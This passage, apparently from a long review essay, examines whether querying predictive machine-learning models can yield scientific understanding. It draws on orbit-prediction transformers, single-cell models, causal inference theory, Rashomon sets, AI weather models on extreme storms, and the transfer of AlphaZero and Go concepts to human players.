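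Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins, but this worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that the likely reason is that the model forecasts far ahead by taking its own predictions as input, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the Sun or flies off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, the model predicted more accurately than the version with bins, however much training data they used.

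But this model's activations matched Kepler's ellipses better than Newton's forces. It could draw on the last 100 positions, which is plenty for fitting a curve. Newton's mechanics needs only two. If **r**(t) is the planet's position now and Δt is a short time step, then

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

The first two terms give the planet's next position if it kept moving straight at its current speed. The last term adds the effect of gravity through **a**, the acceleration towards the star, which depends only on where the planet is now. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a model that could use only the last two positions. The table shows how well linear probes could read each kind of quantity from the two models.

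| Positions available to the model | Forces (R²) | Shape of the ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

An ordinary transformer can come to represent gravitational force even if nobody builds the idea of force into it, so the failure that Vafa and colleagues found was not inevitable. But the result makes prediction look like an even worse guide to mechanism. The model with 100 positions, which fitted ellipses as Kepler did, forecast orbits more accurately than the model with two, which represented Newton's force. Fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise than working from the latest two. A scientist who kept only the best predictor would therefore have discarded the model that had learned the force.

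Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model would use Newton's mechanics on a new task, while Liu and colleagues tested whether a probe could find forces in a model's activations. In the simulated orbits that Liu and colleagues used, the star always had the same mass, so their model could predict the orbits without learning how force depends on mass. They speculate that a model that had learned Newton's forces would also work in situations unlike its training data.

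The researchers also acknowledge that they knew what they were looking for. They tried two positions because Newton's equation needs two, and they probed for force because they knew that it explains the orbits. A scientist studying an unfamiliar system could train models with different limits, but could not tell from their accuracy which had learned the mechanism.

### Cells and molecules

Biologists know only parts of the mechanisms that control a cell, but they can test a model against those parts. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on measurements of gene activity in single cells (about 33 million cells for scGPT). Both use attention weights, which determine how much information about one gene affects the processing of another. A strong weight might mean that one gene regulates the other by switching it on or off. It might also reflect only co-expression, the tendency of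 two genes to be active in the same cells, perhaps because a third gene controls both.

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran 37 analyses to tell these apart. The attention weights reflected biology, including interactions between proteins in the early layers and gene regulation in the late ones. But they were little help in predicting the effects of disturbing a gene. Attention weights and plain correlations gave an AUROC of about 0.70, while simple baselines that used information about individual genes reached 0.81 to 0.88. Disabling the attention heads that seemed to represent regulation did not make the model's predictions worse, so the model probably did not depend on them.

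The models might represent regulation somewhere other than in their attention weights, so *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) examined the activations of the same two models. Between 29% and 59% of the features matched known biology, and many formed groups that were active together. But the features rarely responded to a disturbed gene in the specific way expected from regulation, with a score of only 6.2%. The paper attributes this to the models rather than the method, and recommends training that takes disturbed genes into account.

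Tests of the models' predictions agree with this. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a comparison in which single-cell foundation models did not yet beat simpler baselines at predicting the effects of such disturbances. These models' shortcomings are easier to detect than the orbit model's, because its forecasts did not reveal that anything was missing.

Co-folding models predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together. A biologist can test without a laboratory whether such a model has learned the physics involved. The molecule sits in a pocket of the protein because it has room there and the electric charges suit it. The biologist can change the protein's sequence so that bulky amino acids fill the pocket, then run the model again. A model that had learned the physics should move the molecule elsewhere or report low confidence, while one that relied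 on the protein's resemblance to known examples might put the molecule back in the pocket, where it no longer fits. The second kind of model could still be useful for natural proteins, but a biologist could not rely on it to find out what holds the molecule in place.

### Does opacity matter if the evidence is good?

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can gain understanding from a model without knowing much about its inner workings. In her view, the main obstacle is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the real phenomenon.

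She starts with a simulation by Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know why so many neighbourhoods are segregated. Two kinds of coins occupy a checkerboard, and a coin moves if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. The two kinds soon separate. Nobody needs to follow individual coins, or know whether the simulation was run by hand or on a computer, to see that mild preferences could produce segregation. To learn whether they do so in real cities, researchers needed evidence about why people move, which they began to collect only years later.

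Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are equally opaque. One recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is a good guide to cancer, so link uncertainty is low. Another, called Deep Patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did unexpectedly badly on uncomplicated diabetes, possibly because doctors test for it at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third network was shown dating-site photographs of two people and predicted which one was gay, with 91% accuracy for men and 83% for women when it had five pictures of each person. Its developers saw this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also used grooming and the way people pose for such pictures. Sullivan argues that opacity therefore cannot explain why the three networks offer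 different amounts of understanding.

The comparison with Schelling's model is limited because nobody knows the corresponding rule for a trained network. Researchers knew the rule for moving Schelling's coins, so they knew which fact about real people to check. In the skin-cancer case, most of the understanding seems to come from what doctors already knew.

*Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) offers AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample, because much good evidence connects it to real proteins, yet it does not explain why they fold. Sullivan could reply that this evidence concerns finished shapes, so link uncertainty about the process of folding is still high. But to reduce that uncertainty, scientists would have to find out what the network relies on, which is difficult because the network is opaque.

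Beisbart argues in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that to understand an event from a network's prediction, a scientist must have an explanation that is at least roughly correct, have good reasons to accept it, and be able to reason with it. Suppose a network forecasts a thunderstorm. Its forecast amounts to an argument that there will be a storm because the air now has certain temperatures and pressures, and later conditions depend on these in the way the network calculates. A conventional forecast uses physical equations to get from present to later conditions. The network might contain something equivalent, but scientists usually do not know whether it does, so they have no explanation to accept or reason with.

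Beisbart describes the network that recovered Newton's law as a case of "explanation in, explanation out", because its designers had to build much of an explanation into it before they knew it contained one. Liu and colleagues supplied far less of the explanation, but they also needed to know about force to recognise it.

He also considers whether predictive success alone could show that a network contains an explanation. He finds it plausible that a network would have to track real laws or causes to predict correctly across an extremely broad range of cases, but he thinks present networks are too narrow for this argument. The orbit model supports his caution, since it predicted orbits in solar systems it had never encountered but failed to apply Newton's mechanics.

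Beisbart accepts that scientists can learn from a network in other ways. In one of his examples, Knüsel and Baumberger trained a machine-learning model (not a neural network) on the Earth's temperature record. They ran it once with the human influence on the planet's energy balance and once without, and only the run with that influence reproduced the observed warming. This is incremental querying with just two queries. The comparison supports a human cause for the warming only if the model responds to removing that influence as the real climate would.

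Scientists can sometimes check what a model relies on without tracing how it works. Boge and Mosig describe experiments on networks that particle physicists had trained to separate signals from background noise. The physicists suspected that the networks had learned certain known physical quantities from the data. Adding those quantities to the data hardly improved performance, while removing all information about them ruined it. This is good evidence that the networks used the quantities, but it doesn't show how the networks stored them. Like a probe, the method works only for quantities that someone can already name.

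Sullivan and her critics therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A scientist has to know which features of the world a network's predictions depend on, but does not have to follow every calculation in it. Sullivan allows for this requirement, noting that maps of the parts of an image most important to a network's prediction can reveal that it tells wolves from dogs by the snow in the background.

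### Building mechanisms in

A reliable prediction can fail without warning when the mechanism behind it is unknown. Boge and Mosig give the example of scurvy. The British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons for all sailors in 1797, after an experiment had shown that lemons cured the disease. For more than a century, the remedy sometimes failed because people had boiled the juice to preserve it, stored it in copper or replaced the lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody could explain the failures until scientists identified vitamin C as the active ingredient.

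Posner and colleagues want to build models around mechanisms from the start. From the orbit and single-cell results, they conclude that nobody can simply extract an explanation from a finished model, and that developers must encourage one to form during training. They propose a "mechanistic world model", which would learn variables, a library of reusable mechanisms, and a structure that determines which mechanism acts on which variables. In the solar system, masses and positions would be variables. Gravity would be a single mechanism with places for two bodies, and the structure would list the pairs of bodies that fill those places. Training would minimise the sum of three quantities:

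complexity of the variables and mechanisms + penalty for failing to reuse mechanisms + prediction error

One law for all 465 pairs of bodies would therefore be better than 465 separate rules that predict equally well. Posner and colleagues say no existing system does all of this, although several do parts of it.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues partly support this proposal. Their transformer represented forces accurately only after they restricted what it could use, which is a way of encouraging a model to learn a mechanism during training. But the restriction was slight. They added no library of mechanisms or penalty for complexity, and trained the model only to predict the next position. If such a small change can be enough, developers may not need anything as elaborate as a mechanistic world model, at least for simple systems.

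Their results also conflict with another of Posner and colleagues' expectations, that the concepts behind good explanations should lead to better predictions. The model that fitted ellipses predicted ordinary orbits better. Newton's mechanics should have the advantage in less familiar situations, such as a planet passing close to a second star, but Liu and colleagues did not test any. Training that rewards only accuracy on familiar cases may therefore favour a model without the mechanism.

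Posner and colleagues concede that large enough predictive models might acquire mechanisms through scale alone. One reason for doubt is that Liu and colleagues found that the binned model's map of space improved much more slowly once the model had a large amount of data. But they studied small transformers and very simple motion, so the result is weak evidence about much larger models trained on many kinds of data. The evidence supports the claim that training for prediction does not guarantee that a model learns a mechanism, but it does not yet show that developers must build one in.

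## What can no series of questions to the model settle?

Even if a model fits its training data perfectly and a scientist can query it without limit, the queries cannot answer some questions about the world, because worlds with different answers could have produced exactly the same data. To answer those questions, the scientist needs something more, such as a new experiment, a model trained on other data, or an assumption about how the system works.

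### Finding a gene on and switching it on

A biologist collects microbes from soil and records whether each one has gene A on and whether it grows. Gene A is on in half of them. Of the microbes with A on, 80% grow, compared with 20% of those with A off. A model trained on these records learns both percentages exactly.

The biologist now wants to know how many would grow if they switched A on in every microbe. That would be an intervention, or setting a variable from outside instead of observing the value it happens to take. At least two worlds fit the records.

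In one world, gene A causes growth, so switching it on everywhere makes 80% of the microbes grow. In the other, gene A has no effect on growth. Half the microbes come from damp soil, which turns gene A on and separately allows 80% of them to grow. The rest come from dry soil, where A stays off and 20% grow. Switching A on everywhere leaves growth at 20% among the microbes from dry soil, so the total share that grows is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%.

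The model predicts 80% in both worlds. Even in the second world, this is the right prediction for a microbe that the biologist *finds* with A on, so testing the model on new records would not reveal a fault. Looking inside the model would not tell the two worlds apart either, because identical records would have produced an identical model.

The biologist could settle the matter with an experiment, tossing a coin for each microbe and setting gene A accordingly. The coin has no connection with the soil, so microbes from damp and dry soil will be about equally common in both groups, even if the biologist doesn't suspect that soil matters. If A causes growth, 80% of one group and 20% of the other will grow; if it doesn't, half of each group will.

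The records for the 20-gene cell came from experiments of this kind, in which biologists switched the genes, so its model can predict the effects of switching them. Many other models, including weather models and Deep Patient, learn only from observation.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves that the soil example is typical. The paper describes a system as a set of mechanisms, each of which sets the value of one recorded variable using other recorded variables and unrecorded background factors. Together, the mechanisms determine the answers to questions at the three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguished.

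| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Seeing | How often do microbes with gene A on grow? |
| Doing | How many would grow if someone switched A on? |
| Imagining | This microbe had A on and did not grow. Would it have grown with A off? |

The theorem states that for almost every set of mechanisms, the answers at one level do not determine the answers at the next. "Almost every" means that a set drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero chance of being an exception. There are no exceptions between seeing and doing. For any set of mechanisms, another set produces the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. When the recorded variables are related, the proof builds the second set much like the damp-soil world. One hidden factor sets every recorded variable, with probabilities that match the observations, and the recorded variables do not affect one another. No amount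 of data or computing time removes this limit, and *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) extends the theorem to causal models built from neural networks.

An intervention can have the opposite of the effect that observations suggest. In an invented example, Bareinboim and colleagues consider a drug for a disease that a quarter of patients resist. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. The drug kills every patient without resistance. Survival is higher among patients who take it because doctors mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this example only resistant patients have.

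A stated assumption can close the gap. Suppose the records include blood pressure, and the biologist assumes that doctors' choices depended on nothing else that affects survival. Patients with the same blood pressure are then comparable whether or not they took the drug. The figures in the example give these survival rates:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
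|---|---|---|---|
| High | 23.75% | 100% | 70% |
| Normal | 76.25% | 1.6% | 30.7% |

Weighting each row by its share of patients gives 25% with the drug and 40% without it, which are the correct answers for the two policies. A biologist could get them from a model trained only on the records by setting the drug to "taken" for every patient, keeping the recorded blood pressure and averaging the predictions, then repeating this with the drug set to "not taken". Freiesleben, König and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, point out that a common tool for studying models, the partial dependence plot, computes this kind of average. The plot shows a causal effect if the model predicts as well as possible and the assumption is true. The biologist cannot confirm the assumption from the records. If doctors had also spotted resistance in some way that nobody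 wrote down, the same queries would give a wrong answer without any sign of the error.

The other remedy is to use data from real interventions. Freiesleben and colleagues note that a model trained on both observational and interventional data can learn to predict accurately under interventions, and that its responses to changed inputs then reflect causes in the world.

Observation can still reduce the number of experiments needed. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) proves that, in almost all systems, two inputs that predict the same outcome probabilities in observed data also have the same effect when an experimenter sets them. An experimenter could therefore use a model's predictions to sort inputs into groups and test one input from each group.

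Even experiments cannot always show what would have happened to a particular patient under a different treatment. Suppose half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, who would have recovered without it. A randomised trial gives the same result either way, so a model trained on the trial cannot show whether a patient who took the treatment and died would otherwise have lived. An assumption helps here too. If the treatment never harms anyone, equal recovery rates mean that it does nothing. Without an assumption like this, researchers would have to find and measure whatever distinguishes the patients it saves from those it kills.

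### Many good models with different reasons

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman described what he called the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his definition, that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" of the data with about the same minimum error rate. Breiman worried that two statisticians could fit different models equally well to the same data and reach different conclusions about nature's mechanism.

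Suppose genes 4 and 12 are always both on or both off in the microbes a biologist collected. One model predicts growth from gene 4 and another from gene 12, and both are right about every microbe collected. If the biologist asks about a microbe with gene 4 on and gene 12 off, the models disagree. Neither answer is evidence about that microbe, since no such microbe was in the data. But the disagreement shows the biologist which microbe to build and test.

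Models can differ this much in practice. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared how the ten best models for each of 81 data sets ranked the input variables by importance. In one case, a variable came first in some models and eleventh out of 20 in others, although the models' accuracy was nearly identical. A scientist who had trained only one of those models would have reported its ranking without knowing that a similarly accurate model gave a different one.

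Cynthia Rudin of Duke University and her colleagues see an opportunity in this. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), they use the term "Rashomon set" for all the models of a given type that predict about as well as the best one. They report that noisy data tend to produce large sets, and that large sets tend to go with models that are both simple and accurate, which helps anyone who wants a model they can read. But a simple model from a large set is one of many that fit the data, and its simplicity doesn't make it the true one.

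A scientist can also study the whole set of good models. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), by Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, measures the least and the most that any good model relies on each variable. If the lowest figure is high, no model of that type predicts well without the variable. In the example of the linked genes, the lowest figure for gene 4 would be zero, because the second model ignores it. Breiman had suggested combining many good models into one. Fisher and colleagues object that there may be many equally good combinations, so the same ambiguity could arise in choosing among them.

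Agreement across the set is stronger evidence than one model's ranking, but it shows only that the data support a relationship, not that the relationship is causal. In the soil example, every accurate model relies on gene A, even in the world where gene A does nothing. Models trained on the same data also share its gaps, so they can all be wrong in the same way. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) suggests engaging more deeply with the subject itself. For instance, a biologist who knows what gene 12 makes might have grounds to rule out the second model before doing any experiment.

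### Variables that nobody recorded

Dampness confused the biologist in the soil example because the records had no column for it. Missing variables also create other problems, even for questions that aren't about causes.

Suppose the 20-gene cell also needs an unrecorded 21st gene that is on in 90% of cells. The best possible model predicts a 90% chance of growth for every cell that has gene 4 and a working enzyme. It would make the same prediction if there were no 21st gene and one in ten of these cells failed by chance. Freiesleben and colleagues note that even an ideal model makes errors when its inputs do not determine the outcome, so a large error doesn't necessarily mean the model is poor. A biologist could distinguish the two explanations by growing many copies of each such cell. If a hidden gene is responsible, a given cell's copies will either all grow or all fail, whereas if failure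 is due to chance, about a tenth of every cell's copies will fail.

A variable that never changed in the data is harder to notice. If biologists grew every cell at 37°C, temperature would cause no errors, and the model's predictions could be perfect. A scientist might then conclude that nothing is missing. The model would fail only when somebody grew the cells at another temperature, much as lemon juice stopped curing scurvy when people began to store it in copper.

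Some unrecorded variables leave traces in the recorded data, as the planets' masses did in the orbits from which a network recovered the law of gravity. If damp soil changed the activity of other recorded genes, a model could use that activity to estimate how damp the soil was, and a biologist could compare microbes from similarly damp soil. Without such traces, someone has to think of the missing variable and then measure it or change it on purpose.

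### Hurricanes stronger than any in the training data

Scientists often want to ask about conditions more extreme than any on record. A model returns an answer to such questions just as it does to any other. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether these answers are accurate. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event so rare that it does not appear in the records.

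They used FourCastNet, a weather model that learns from a global record of the atmosphere from 1979 to 2015. A hurricane is rated from Category 1 to Category 5, and a stronger storm has lower air pressure at its centre. They made a version of the record without any moment when pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 storms and a quarter of the data. A control version kept the strong storms but lost a quarter of the data at random. Two more versions left out strong storms only in the western Pacific or only in the North Atlantic. They trained five copies of FourCastNet on each of the five versions, including the full record, which gave 25 models.

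The test was to forecast 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. Models trained on strong storms did fairly well, although they tended to make the storms too weak, while models trained without strong storms failed consistently. In all of the latter models' forecasts for Hurricane Lee in 2023, the storm weakened at first and then slowly recovered, and its pressure never fell below 980 hectopascals in five days. When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from a storm already stronger than any in the training data, the models predicted that it would weaken.

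These models were as accurate as the others on ordinary global weather, on weaker storms and on the paths of the strong ones, and nothing in their output indicated a problem. Comparing forecasts did not reveal the error either, because five separately trained copies, each run from 51 slightly different starting states, all made the same kind of mistake about Lee. A scientist who had only these models could have queried them thousands of times and wrongly concluded that tropical storms stop strengthening at about 980 hectopascals, when that limit came from the training data.

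The range of a single variable is a poor guide to what the training data cover. Even the record without strong hurricanes contained many pressures below 988 hectopascals, in storms outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from a different source, and training on them did not help the models. Examples from another ocean did help, since models trained without strong western Pacific storms still forecast that all 13 Pacific test storms would intensify. For three of those storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full record.

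The result may not contradict Hakim and Masanam's finding that Pangu-Weather responded realistically to disturbances unlike anything in its training data. Their disturbances were small and local, and a model could learn how air responds to these from everyday weather, whereas a Category 5 hurricane may depend on processes that are barely visible in weaker storms.

Research from 2026 suggests that newer models handle many extremes well. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that AI systems that forecast a range of outcomes beat leading physics-based systems for most of the variables examined, even for events beyond the local record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) finds the same for record-breaking heat. Results for tropical cyclones are mixed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026)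 reports that Google DeepMind's FGN predicted storm positions better than a leading physics-based system for about 90% of the 41 storms compared in 2025, but the peak winds it predicted were still too weak.

Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers score forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) shows that the physics-based model it studied forecasts record-breaking events much more often than AI models do. It therefore scores better than they do if researchers look only at records that occurred, but tends to score worse if they also penalise false alarms heavily.

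However, an event that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. In 2024 Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest figure for its region in the training data, and *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and another AI model forecast it up to eight days ahead. The models may have learned from similar storms in other regions, much as FourCastNet learned about Pacific storms from other oceans. Forecasting a local record therefore does not show that a model can forecast an event unlike any in its training data, which is what Sun and colleagues tested. They studied only one older model and one type of storm. They expect the result to apply to other models that learn in the same way, but call this speculation.

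The most direct check, following Sun and colleagues, is to remove the most extreme cases from the training data, retrain, and test whether the new model predicts them. This shows how well that kind of model extrapolates, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will predict events more extreme than any on record. As a remedy, Sun and colleagues favour simulating very strong storms with physics-based models and adding them to the training data.

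A physics-based model can also check a surprising answer. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and searched for small changes to the surrounding weather that would make a weather model steer it into the United States. They found a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Emergency planners could use such a scenario, but other simulations should reproduce it before anyone treats it as a fact about the Atlantic.

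### Systems that may have no shortcut

Some systems may have no explanation shorter than their full behaviour, even for someone who knows every rule they follow. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to work through every step.

His main examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each either 0 or 1, that all change together by a fixed rule. Under rule 110, a cell's next value depends on its own value and its two neighbours' values. It becomes 0 if all three are 1, or if the cell and its right-hand neighbour are both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. The rule is easy to apply, but with a suitable starting row the automaton can carry out any computation a computer can. A general shortcut for predicting rule 110 would therefore be a shortcut for every computation,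 and computer scientists have strong reasons to think that no such shortcut exists.

If most natural systems were like this, looking for short laws would often be futile. *Prediction* (2010) describes Wolfram as having largely given up on finding mathematical laws for such systems and searching instead for simple programs that reproduce their patterns. If a system had no short and exact account, questioning a predictive model of it could not produce one.

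Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, reply that scientists rarely need every detail. They grouped neighbouring cells of an automaton into larger "supercells", looked at these only every few steps, and searched for a simpler rule that predicts them exactly from the supercells alone. They found such rules for automata in all four of Wolfram's classes, which range from automata that quickly settle down to those with the most complex behaviour. According to *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008), rule 110 becomes a much simpler, predictable system when viewed this way.

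According to that paper, the same should hold for all the natural and social sciences, but its evidence comes only from rows of cells with exactly known rules. Grouping discards information, so the simpler rule may not cover what a scientist wants to know. Israeli and Goldenfeld also caution that a grouped description can be smaller than the original without being any easier to predict.

A predictive model's success is evidence about whether a process is irreducible, meaning that its outcome can be found only by simulating each step. AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating each movement of the folding chain, so for many natural proteins there must be some shortcut from sequence to approximate shape. To learn about the steps in between, a scientist may still have to observe or simulate the folding, or ask a coarser question, such as which parts of the chain fold first.

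## Do people come away understanding more?

A scientist can get the answer to a question from a model without understanding it. Researchers can test for understanding by giving the scientist new problems to solve without the model. The best evidence so far comes from games and puzzles, where answers are easy to score, rather than from work on proteins or weather.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a biologist has been questioning the model of the 20-gene cell. A colleague closes the program and asks the biologist to predict what ten new cells will do. If the colleague picks the cells at random, a biologist who wrongly believes that only gene 4 matters will still get about nine right. The colleague should include cells with gene 4 on and both enzyme genes off, because the wrong rule and the right one give different predictions for them. The colleague could also ask about a food that doesn't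 need to be broken down, to test whether the biologist knows what the enzymes do.

A high score might not mean that the model helped. The biologist may have known the answers beforehand, or might have learned as much from an afternoon with ordinary laboratory records. A fair test measures people's understanding before and after they use the model, and compares them with a control group that spends the same time studying without it.

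Computer scientists call a program an "ultra-strong" learner if people can correctly use what it teaches them. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Muggleton and colleagues with a program that learns logical rules. Participants could not reliably work out a relational concept (one like "grandparent", which depends on how things are connected) from the training examples alone, but they could apply the program's definition to new cases. The paper proposes a harder test for science, in which people who have learned from an AI must solve problems, predict observations or design experiments that were beyond them before.

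Barman and colleagues' proposed benchmark could supply the questions for such a test, if the person answers them without the model. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a narrower test. A model teaches someone one of its own concepts, using examples and quizzes that expose gaps, and the person then judges whether the concept applies to new examples.

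### Chess concepts from inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games or advice. It plays better than any person, so it may use ideas that people don't know. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for such ideas inside the program and tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

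AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead along promising lines of play. In any position, the search chooses one line and rejects others. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations z along both kinds of line, then looked for a list of weights v that made the total v·z higher at each step of the chosen line than at the same step of the rejected ones. Of these lists, they took the one with the smallest weights overall, which leaves most weights at zero. For example, if a layer held only two numbers, and these were (3, 5) in the chosen line and (1, 5) in the rejected one, all the weight would go on the first number. Reversing the comparison finds things that a plan avoids.

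Each list of weights is a candidate concept, a direction in the activations that may help explain why AlphaZero prefers certain plans. Unlike a probe, this method doesn't require anyone to name the concept in advance. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. The stronger version should score about 61% against the weaker one, so the two differ in something AlphaZero learned late.

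Schut and colleagues tested whether each candidate concept could be taught. They collected positions that exemplified the concept and used as the student an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of them. They trained the student on some of the positions and tested it on the others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students improved much more when trained on positions for the remaining concepts than on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

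The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers broke down the activations from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games into basic patterns, then tried to rebuild each concept from each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns rebuilt it more accurately, however many patterns they used. This removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The measure is relative, so an idea can fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones and still be familiar to a grandmaster. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that a complex new concept may be closely related to known ones.

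Each grandmaster first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and afterward tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
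| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The changes here are calculated from the counts. The paper prints +6 for the fourth player, which would fit a score of 7 out of 16. Together, the four players went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and did worse on two.

Four grandmasters are too few to show how much other players would learn, and the experiment had no control group for them. The researchers trained some of the student networks on random AlphaZero positions for comparison, but no grandmaster studied random positions. Some of the grandmasters' gain may therefore have come from practice, or from learning a general lesson that AlphaZero tends to play strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility, but argue that players at this level already look for moves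 that are not obvious.

Luck is also hard to rule out with only four puzzles per concept. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, an estimate of how far chance typically moves the average. That would make chance a very unlikely explanation. But if the standard error is meant to measure variation among the 13 concepts, the reported gains and losses imply that it should be at least 0.3. The evidence is therefore weaker than the printed figure suggests, though it still points towards learning.

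### What the grandmasters learned

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakens the king's position so much that White can later give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

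A second puzzle for the same concept involves an unusual pawn advance in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. They roughly describe the concept as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but AlphaZero supplied no description and the players saw only examples. A player could have found the right move in a new puzzle without being able to say what that puzzle had in common with the others. The researchers collected the players' comments on their thinking but scored only their moves.

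The experiment is therefore better evidence that people can learn to *recognise* something new from a model than that they can learn *why* it works. The players' performance still meets a large part of the definition of understanding, because they had to deal with new cases without AlphaZero's help. As a next step, Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves and see AlphaZero's replies. This incremental querying would let a grandmaster ask what goes wrong if the bishop moves directly to its square.

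### Seventy-one years of Go

Professional players of the board game Go provide a much larger sample. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed in 2017. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game.

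They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to judge every move. Each move's score is 100 minus the gap between the chance of winning after KataGo's choice and the chance after the player's. If KataGo's choice gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. Average scores changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

The players also became more original. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that produced a sequence not found in the records of earlier games. After the programs appeared, these moves came earlier in the game than expected from the previous trend, and they were better. Before the programs, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar ones, other things being equal. Afterwards the gap was 0.09 points, because familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel ones by 1.11.

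Players might have memorised the programs' moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memorising would not help. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games differ from every earlier game by move 21. Players also responded better immediately after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line. The researchers then added 600,000 moves from a program to the older records, so that a move copied from similar games would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

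These checks make it very unlikely that professionals only played whole sequences from memory, but they are weaker evidence against smaller kinds of copying. A player can memorise a pattern for one corner and use it in a game whose overall position is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also be another program's first choice, or KataGo's own second. Nearly all professionals gained access to the programs at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without access. The long flat period before 2016 still makes a coincidence unlikely.

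Players could copy some patterns and still understand the game, since chess and Go players have always learned by studying strong games. The data show that professionals now play better by themselves, but they don't include the players' reasons, so they don't show whether a professional could explain why a move that teachers used to discourage is good.

### A discovery that people could put into words

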